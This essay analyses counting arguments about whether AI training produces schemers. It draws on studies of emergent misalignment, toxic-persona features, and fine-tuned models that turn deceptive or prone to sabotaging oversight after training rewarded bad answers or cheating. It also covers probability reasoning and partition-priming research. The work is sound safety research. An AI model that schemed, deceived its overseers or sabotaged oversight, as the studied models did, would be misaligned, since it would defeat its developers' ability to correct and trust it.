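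General misalignment appeared even when the researchers trained a model without examples to copy, using only a score that went up when its advice was wrong. A score carries far less information than a set of written answers, yet it was enough to move the model into a large group of behaviours. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

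To see what had changed inside the models, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest is active on speech by morally dubious characters, so they call it the "toxic persona". Adding it to a normal model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity suppressed the bad behaviour. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from human writing before fine-tuning begins. Turning up a bad character makes the model more likely to give bad car advice, as it is being trained to do, but also brings out the character's other habits.

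There must also be settings of the weights that make a model give bad car advice but behave decently otherwise. Fine-tuning seems not to reach them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by training a model on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. No run produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved noticeably better elsewhere. They used one model and one dataset, and they acknowledge that all their runs may have reached the same solution.

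These results suggest that networks learn in units larger than separate goals but smaller than "good" and "evil". Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and that those trained on bad advice were more likely to harm the user. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also found several patterns in four openly available models. In one model, three features each produced a different kind of misbehaviour in response to the same question: declarations of megalomania, rigid views on the sexes, and calls for mass mobilisation. In another, a single feature made 62 percent of answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on harmful examples made no more than 35 percent misaligned in any of the four models.

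Vetter and colleagues also traced the features to ordinary web documents, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. What a network learns therefore depends on the form of the data as well as the subject, and dividing goals by subject leaves out the form.

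The evidence is still in dispute. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of misaligned answers of 27 to 35 percent on unrelated questions for models trained on harmful medical, financial and sports material, which suggests a common effect. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the behaviour brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the cure was less permanent, and models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the reasons for the broad effect remain contested, and measured rates can change a good deal when a different judge scores the same answers.

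If training treats groups of similar goals as single units, paperclips and staples are probably not two separate routes to a schemer, and adding thumbtacks to the list would add almost nothing to the total weight. This weakens arguments that rely on the number of possible goals. But a group can still have a large weight. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, all 12 combinations of model and subject became broadly misaligned after training on harmful answers, while misalignment stayed below half a percent after training on good ones. Changing the data moved the weight of "broadly misaligned" from almost nothing to almost everything, even though the list of possible goals stayed the same.

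The percentages in these studies are shares of a model's answers, not weights on groups of goals. The models also aren't schemers, because they give openly bad answers after training that rewarded bad answers, while a schemer gives good ones. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks, which comes a little closer to scheming. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

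### Cancelling 2¹⁰⁰

Carlsmith uses an invented ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals to one non-schemer goal. After k halvings of the remaining schemer goals, the odds in favour of schemers are 2¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ to 1. A hundred halvings would make the odds even, and 110 would make them 1,024 to 1 against schemers, or a schemer probability of about 0.1 percent.

At each moment in training there is only one network, not a set of goals from which half are discarded. The "remaining" goals therefore have to be the ones that training could still end in, and halving them means that each step makes non-schemers twice as likely relative to schemers.

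That is a strong preference, but a much weaker one would be enough. If each step reduces the odds of a schemer by 1 percent, it takes about 6,900 steps to cancel the ratio. If each step reduces them by one part in ten thousand, it takes about 693,000 steps, still fewer than a large training run may have. But at one part in a million, a million steps reduce the odds only by a factor of 2.7, which is tiny compared with the starting ratio.

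The calculation assumes that training's preference for non-schemers lasts throughout training. Suppose training disfavours schemers because they have to do extra reasoning about when to behave well. The first few steps might eliminate the schemers that reason slowly, leaving only quick ones that the same preference can't remove. A hundred halvings would require something like a hundred independent reasons for training to prefer a non-schemer, or one reason that keeps applying however far training goes. We can't learn whether such a reason exists by counting training steps.

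Training could also favour schemers. If each step did so by a factor of two, a hundred steps would raise the odds to 2²⁰⁰. Early on, reward can help determine which group training favours, because a model that wants paperclips and doesn't yet understand that it is in training has no reason to collect coins. Once it understands and schemes, reward no longer distinguishes it from a non-schemer.

The figure of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, treats every goal as equally likely at the start. The volumes that Scherlis and Belrose estimate have far larger exponents. The exponent for Pythia 31M is 360 million, so changing it by less than one ten-millionth would change the volume by a factor of 10³⁰. If a non-schemer's neighbourhood were 10³⁰ times larger than each schemer's, the difference in volume would cancel the count before training began to prefer either. If each schemer's neighbourhood were 10³⁰ times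 larger instead, the ratio would be 10⁶⁰ in favour of schemers. Current estimates of volume are far too imprecise to distinguish these cases.

### Has anyone weighed schemers?

None of these studies measured the ratio of schemers' weight to non-schemers' weight, which appears to be unknown. Scherlis and Belrose mention scheming only once, as something they hope their estimators can eventually help detect.

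The simplest way to measure the weight on scheming would be to train many models and count the schemers. If researchers trained 10,000 and found none, they could be about 95 percent confident that the weight is below 0.03 percent for that kind of model and training. About 3,000 runs would be enough to test Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 percent. If each run had a 25 percent chance of producing a schemer, there would be only about a 4 percent chance of seeing none in eleven runs.

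That last test might be unfair to Carlsmith. His 25 percent could mean that a quarter of training runs would produce a schemer, or that there is a one in four chance that nearly all of them would. On the second reading, the 25 percent is a degree of belief about the weight, which is itself close to 0 or 1. We would then learn almost everything from a few runs, and little more from thousands.

Both versions of the tally need models capable enough to scheme, which are expensive to train even once. They also need a reliable way to recognise a schemer that behaves well whenever anyone is checking. Measuring volume only partly solves the first problem. Researchers could train a schemer on purpose, as they did with the poisoned networks, and compare its neighbourhood with that of an ordinary model. They would learn how much volume that one schemer occupies, but not how likely training is to reach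 it or how many other schemers there are.

Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the size of the region of starting parameters from which training leads to a given behaviour. This would avoid the gap, because that size is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour.

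## Do many ways to scheme still count if no division is privileged?

Nobody can yet estimate the probability that training produces a schemer, so anyone who worries about scheming has to judge it by other means. Counting goals gives them a number only if they can defend one way of dividing goals. Even without that defence, the existence of many ways to become a schemer might give some reason to expect scheming, though it wouldn't fix a probability. Carlsmith's example of Bob's dinner is a good test of this weaker claim because we know roughly how people choose restaurants.

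### Restaurants or cuisines?

Suppose Bob chose a restaurant in an area with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, and we know nothing about his tastes. If every restaurant is equally likely, the probability that he chose a Chinese one is 10/12, or 83 percent. If every cuisine is equally likely, it is 33 percent.

A two-level rule extends the count of cuisines to particular restaurants by giving each cuisine a third of the probability and dividing that third evenly among its restaurants. The Mexican restaurant gets 33 percent and each of the ten Chinese restaurants gets 3.3 percent. If an eleventh Chinese restaurant opens, the probability of Chinese food rises from 83 to 85 percent when we count restaurants, but stays at 33 percent under the two-level rule.

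Which rule does better depends on how Bob chooses. Suppose he gives every restaurant a quality score between 0 and 10, with all scores equally likely. He then adds a bonus to any restaurant that serves his favourite cuisine, and goes wherever the total is highest. We don't know his favourite, so we give each cuisine a one-third chance of being it.

| Bonus for the favourite cuisine | Probability of Chinese food |
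|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 5 points | 59% |
| 10 points | 33% |

With no bonus, each of the twelve restaurants has the same chance of being the best, and ten are Chinese, so the best one is Chinese ten times out of twelve on average. With a bonus of 10 points, his favourite cuisine always wins, however many restaurants serve the others. With a bonus between 0 and 10, the number of restaurants still matters, because the best of ten scores about 9.1 on average, while a lone restaurant averages 5. Carlsmith is referring to this effect when he says that more restaurants means more variation in quality.

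Someone who doesn't know how much Bob cares about cuisine should therefore assign a probability between 33 and 83 percent, and the number of restaurants should have some effect. But the example assumes that the ten Chinese restaurants get separate scores. If they belong to one chain with one menu and always score the same, they have one chance of being the best instead of ten, and the probability is 33 percent even with no bonus.

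Likewise, the number of schemer goals matters if training's selection among individual goals is strong compared with its selection among whole classes of model, and if training treats paperclips and staples as separate options rather than as versions of one option.

### Both rules applied to the four classes

In the earlier list of twelve high-reward goals, nine belong to schemers and one to each of Carlsmith's other three classes. Schemers get 75 percent of the probability if it is split evenly among goals, but 25 percent if it is split evenly among classes. Under the two-level rule, each schemer goal gets 2.8 percent and each non-schemer goal gets 25 percent. Adding a thousand more schemer goals under this rule would leave the schemers' total at 25 percent.

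The two-level rule therefore solves the problem of the ever-longer list, but somebody still has to choose the classes. Training saints and misgeneralised models both pursue their goals directly, so we could merge them, which would raise the schemers' share to a third. Splitting the reward seekers in two, by Hubinger's distinction between kinds of "reward", would lower it to a fifth. With only two classes, schemers and everything else, it would be half. Bob's cuisines have the same problem, since splitting Chinese food into Sichuan and Cantonese raises its share from a third to a half.

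Mixing the rules doesn't avoid the choice either, because the weights have to come from a belief about how training works rather than from the count. For example, someone who thinks training is equally likely to pick a class first or to pick directly among goals would give schemers a 50 percent probability, halfway between 25 and 75.

### What the hazy argument claims

All of these answers, from 20 to 75 percent, would make scheming a serious possibility. This is the best case for Carlsmith's hazy counting argument, which concludes only that scheming deserves substantive weight. Carlsmith writes that the number of possible schemers "functions to privilege the possibility of scheming".

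Carlsmith develops the point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. He imagines a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. He calls the probability that Bob ate at a Chinese restaurant "hefty", and he thinks it would be strange to be confident that Bob went somewhere else. The probability is 91 percent if we count restaurants and 33 percent if we count cuisines, and "hefty" fairly describes both.

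In a footnote, Carlsmith grants that "hefty" won't be right for every way of dividing the possibilities. Suppose the town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and one restaurant for each of 39 other cuisines. Counting restaurants gives Chinese food a probability of 96 percent, but counting cuisines gives it 2.5 percent. The hazy argument seems to support a hefty probability of scheming because Carlsmith's list has only four classes. If the list had forty equally natural classes, one of them schemers, the same agnosticism would be much less alarming.

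The hazy argument has the same problem even though it gives no exact probability. Halpern and Koller's result applies to minimum probabilities as well as exact ones, so no rule can guarantee schemers even 1 percent under every redescription of the goals. Giving schemers "substantive weight" therefore depends on judging some descriptions more sensible than others.

Carlsmith wouldn't privilege the possibility that a model games its training because it wants the staff who developed it to get raises. He wouldn't argue that this deserves significant weight just because no one has explained why it won't happen. But he says that many different goals lead to scheming, and that this makes scheming more plausible.

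We could lengthen the list of raises too. If the lab has a thousand employees, a model could want a raise for any one of them, or for any group of them. That gives more possible goals than anyone could write down, but it doesn't make the story more plausible, because every version needs the model to care about its developers' pay. Paperclips, happiness and survival have less in common, so a model could come to want one of them without any tendency to want the others. The number of ways to scheme is informative to the extent that the ways are separate. Someone who argues from that number should be able to say what makes two ways separate, and the list of goals doesn't show that.

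### The hazy argument for overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* answers the hazy argument with a second parody: there seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit massively and still do well in training, so we should give that possibility substantive weight unless we have a further reason to think training won't select an overfitter. Belrose and Pope say that many machine learning researchers found this reasoning appealing over the years, and that a large body of evidence now shows its conclusion to be false. They also think the hazy argument still applies the principle of indifference to an ill-defined set of "ways" a model could develop.

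Carlsmith accepts that his reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had the evidence. He doesn't think that would have been a mistake, because people who try to be agnostic will often give substantial probability to things that turn out to be false.

Carlsmith returns to Bob, whose town also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Before hearing what Bob did last week, we might have thought there was a substantial chance that he went to the cinema. Then we learn that he played golf because he likes it better. Carlsmith doubts that this should change our view of Bob's dinner much.

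How much Bob's golf should change the probability that he eats Chinese food depends on whether he chooses meals the way he chooses leisure activities. Suppose he does, and that he is equally likely to be someone who picks any venue at random or someone who first picks a kind of venue at random. Before we hear about the golf, the probability of Chinese food is 62 percent. Someone who picks a kind first has a 33 percent chance of playing golf, against 9 percent for someone who picks any venue, so the golf is evidence that Bob picks a kind first. The probability of Chinese food then falls to 46 percent. If his choice of meals is unrelated to his choice of leisure activities, the probability stays at 62 percent.

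Carlsmith's reply is right about one round of golf, but Belrose and Pope have evidence from many tasks on which networks generalised even though overfitting networks were more numerous. If Bob kept passing over the most numerous option in dozens of different activities, we should conclude that numbers don't influence him. The probability of Chinese food would then fall towards 33 percent but no lower, because it is still one cuisine out of three. Belrose and Pope can therefore use the parody to remove most of the count's influence, but they need evidence that training disfavours schemers to reach a probability like 0.1 percent.

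Carlsmith would welcome that sort of evidence. He compares it to watching Bob, in another city, search for Mexican food among streets of Chinese restaurants. For the argument to work, SGD would have to prefer models with some feature X that non-schemers have and schemers lack. He asks what X is. If X is behaving similarly on training examples and new ones, he points out that a schemer does this too, in one sense, since it pursues the same goal throughout. If X is simplicity, a common explanation for why networks don't overfit, schemers may be simpler than non-schemers.

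Belrose and Pope suggest two properties of neural networks that might count against scheming. First, they describe modern networks as collections of shallower networks, which would struggle to carry out the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. Second, networks tend to learn smooth functions, whose output changes little when the input does, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with it.

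Both are at least claims about training, but neither seems decisive. Adding "not" to an instruction barely changes the input but should reverse what a model does, and useful models learn to respond to it. A model that writes out its reasoning can also spread a long chain of steps over several passes through the network, though developers may then be able to read the plan.

### Mortimer P. Snodgrass

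Carlsmith also complains that the critics don't say how to reason when we know very little. If all you know is that one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, it seems sensible to spread your suspicion roughly evenly over them, even though no one designed the town to behave like dice. The same goes for guessing which room you are in when you wake up in one of a thousand white rooms.

Carlsmith's examples are easier than scheming because nothing we know distinguishes one suspect from another. The same may be true of a paperclip goal and a staple goal, but it isn't true of a schemer goal and a non-schemer goal. The examples do give us reason to think any particular schemer goal is improbable, just as having a thousand suspects is a reason to doubt that Snodgrass is the murderer. But we can't infer from them how likely the murderer is to come from one neighbourhood if the neighbourhoods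 differ in ways that bear on murder.

There are other reasons to take scheming seriously. One commenter on the essay points out that test-takers, job-seekers and politicians often misrepresent their motives to get ahead. The commenter thinks this is enough to make the hypothesis worth considering, but not enough to make it highly likely. Another replies that humans already have the machinery for such strategic reasoning, and that whether AI will develop it is what we are trying to find out. The job-seeker example doesn't depend on how many different things people might want from a job, so objections about how goals are divided don't affect it.

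### Do almost all reasonable divisions agree?

Another claim might hold even if no division is privileged, though it is about friendly goals in general rather than schemers. A commenter on the May 2026 post about counting arguments in AI safety says that friendly goals are rare under almost every sensible division. If so, it wouldn't matter which one we chose.

The post begins with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two end points at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random distance along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it there, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

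The methods in the post all give a probability between a quarter and a half, but other methods give answers outside that range. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. Suppose we measure that distance as a fraction of the radius, raise it to the power k, and treat all values of the result as equally likely. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)ᵏ. The second method in the post has k = 1 and the third has k = 2. With k = 10 the probability is 0.1 percent, and with k = 0.1 it is 93 percent.

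Hardly anyone would choose a chord by the tenth power of a distance, so we might call that method contrived and trust the agreement among the rest. The commenter similarly argues that some ways of describing the space of goals are better than others, and that a description that singles out a concept you happen to like, without good reason, is not a good one. On this view, someone would have to build in a lot of specific information to make friendly goals common. The post's author had already objected that this reasoning is a counting argument about counting arguments.

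That retort is correct if the commenter means that we should count divisions and go with the majority. Agreement among divisions can still be evidence if people arrived at them independently, just as matching stories are evidence when the witnesses haven't spoken to each other. But the usual lists of goals have a common origin. People produce them by thinking of objects and outcomes that a mind could want, and nearly all of those are unfriendly whether we sort them by word, subject or physical size, so agreement among these divisions adds little evidence.

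Several exceptions don't look contrived:

- Stopping at the first of twenty requirements that a goal fails, as a botanist does with a key for identifying plants, made acceptable goals 1 in 21, which is nowhere near vanishingly rare.
- Asking only whether a goal gives some middling importance to human control made 80 percent of the goals in an earlier example acceptable, though this standard doesn't exclude Thorstad's rapid swamping.
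- Sorting goals by the characters that appear in human writing might make acceptable goals common, since most characters aren't tyrants or fanatics. This division has some evidence behind it, because Wang and colleagues explain broad misalignment by a model's taking on such a character. But a character who behaves decently as a shop assistant might not do so with unlimited power.

Giving "friendly" and "unfriendly" a half each is also an exception, but a poor one, for the reason the commenter gave with the cat-girls.

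The commenter's test for a fair division also excludes the information that matters most, which is the training data. The commenter's guess of one chance in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ implies about 33,000 yes-or-no conditions, or roughly four kilobytes, which is a page or two of plain text. Developers train language models on vastly more text than that, and much of it describes what people care about. A description of the possible networks that took the training data into account would contain plenty of specific information, but none of it would have been chosen to produce a preferred result.

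This doesn't show that friendly systems are likely, since a schemer needs the same information to act friendly. Training data may well contain enough information to specify a friendly goal without making the network pursue it.

The cat-girl example also shows how little we can learn from agreement among divisions. Almost every division of goals makes both "wants to build cat-girls" and "wants to help the user" rare, so if we went by rarity alone, we should expect neither. Yet developers routinely produce systems that behave helpfully, and none that are devoted to cat-girls. To distinguish the two goals, we need something besides the count, such as the post author's claim that economic pressures and the culture inside AI companies will very probably select against the cat-girl goal.

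Late in the exchange, the commenter and the author come closer to agreeing. The commenter compares counting with noticing that a mole is growing and has blurred edges: the mole should be tested, but it is already more worrying than one without those features. The author agrees that counting arguments should give us some evidence, and says this may be a disagreement with Belrose and Pope, but adds that the arguments should count for less the further they are from how developers train these systems. The comparison makes counting look a little more reliable than it is. Doctors worry about growing moles because they have records of which moles turned out to be cancer, and nobody has comparable records for lists of goals.

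### Why a long list is persuasive

Carlsmith suspects that scheming may seem to him to deserve weight partly because the people around him discuss it so much. Psychologists have found a more specific reason to distrust such intuitions. People's probability estimates move towards an even split over whatever possibilities a question brings to mind.

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, while the second suggests seven. Across three such pairs of questions, 49 percent of answers to the second kind of wording exactly matched an even split over the longer list (1/7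 in the Sunday question), compared with 19 percent of answers to the first kind.

The effect can also raise probabilities. When the event covered most of the items on the longer list, people gave it an average probability of 72 percent with the wording that suggested the list and 61 percent with the yes-or-no wording. The effect persisted when people had relevant information. Among people who read part of a job candidate's recommendation letter, the median estimate of the candidate's chance of success was 40 percent with the yes-or-no wording and 23 percent with the other. In a choice with real rewards, 23 percent of people took a risky bet described in the yes-or-no way, and 11 percent took it when the description suggested more possibilities.

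Fox and Rottenstreich's samples were small. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, calculated that the betting study would have needed about 508 people to detect an effect of the size it reported, but it had 144. They repeated most of the studies online with 603 Americans, after registering their plans. They found the effect again for two of the three original pairs of questions, for the event that covered most of the list, and for the job candidate, but it was weaker than before. The third pair and the bet gave no consistent support. They describe the replication as mostly successful, while *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

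Studies of how people divide up money and sweets also have mixed results. Ding and Feldman report that one group failed to replicate a study in which people spread their choices across bowls of sweets, while another group succeeded. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* asked members of a college community, many of whom received financial aid, to divide aid among income brackets. They gave more to poorer households but still spread the money across whichever brackets the researchers had drawn. These studies measured allocations, so they bear on the counting argument only indirectly.

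None of these experiments were about AI, but Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* studied something close to what AI forecasters do. Analysts often ask experts to give probabilities for a set of events that the analyst has chosen. Fox and Clemen found that the answers were biased towards an even spread. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust them too little.

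*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which proposes a model of how people judge probabilities, adds that the list of possibilities affects people's estimates more when they know less. We can see why if we treat the even split as one imaginary observation of each possibility. If someone remembers five similar cases, and the event happened in one of them, their estimate is (1 + 1)/(2 + 5), or 29 percent, with two possibilities in mind and (1 + 1)/(7 + 5), or 17 percent, with seven. If they remember a hundred cases, and the event happened in twenty, the estimates are 20.6 and 19.6 percent. People have almost no cases of scheming in very capable systems to remember, so the list might affect their estimates a great deal.

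Giving a range instead of a single figure may not help. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lowest and highest plausible probabilities also shift with the number of possibilities, even though ranges give them a way to avoid the problem. The hazy argument's "substantive weight" is vaguer than a range, and a long list of possible goals, such as paperclips, staples and happiness, could be raising it in the same way. Describing twenty kinds of harmless model could lower it.

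There may be a way to correct for this. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mixture of the support a person sees for an event and an even split over the possibilities. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 10 percent chance of scheming, but the even split gets 40 percent of the weight in every answer. The forecaster would put the chance of scheming at 26 percent when asked a yes-or-no question, 16 percent when dividing probability among Carlsmith's four classes, and 36 percent when dividing it among the list of twelve goals.

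If the model is right, the differences between the answers show how much the lists affect them. Moving from four classes to twelve goals raises the schemers' share of the list by 50 points and the forecaster's answer by 20, so the even split has a weight of 40 percent. Removing its effect recovers the 10 percent. That figure would no longer depend on how the question listed the goals, but it would only be as good as the forecaster's evidence about training.
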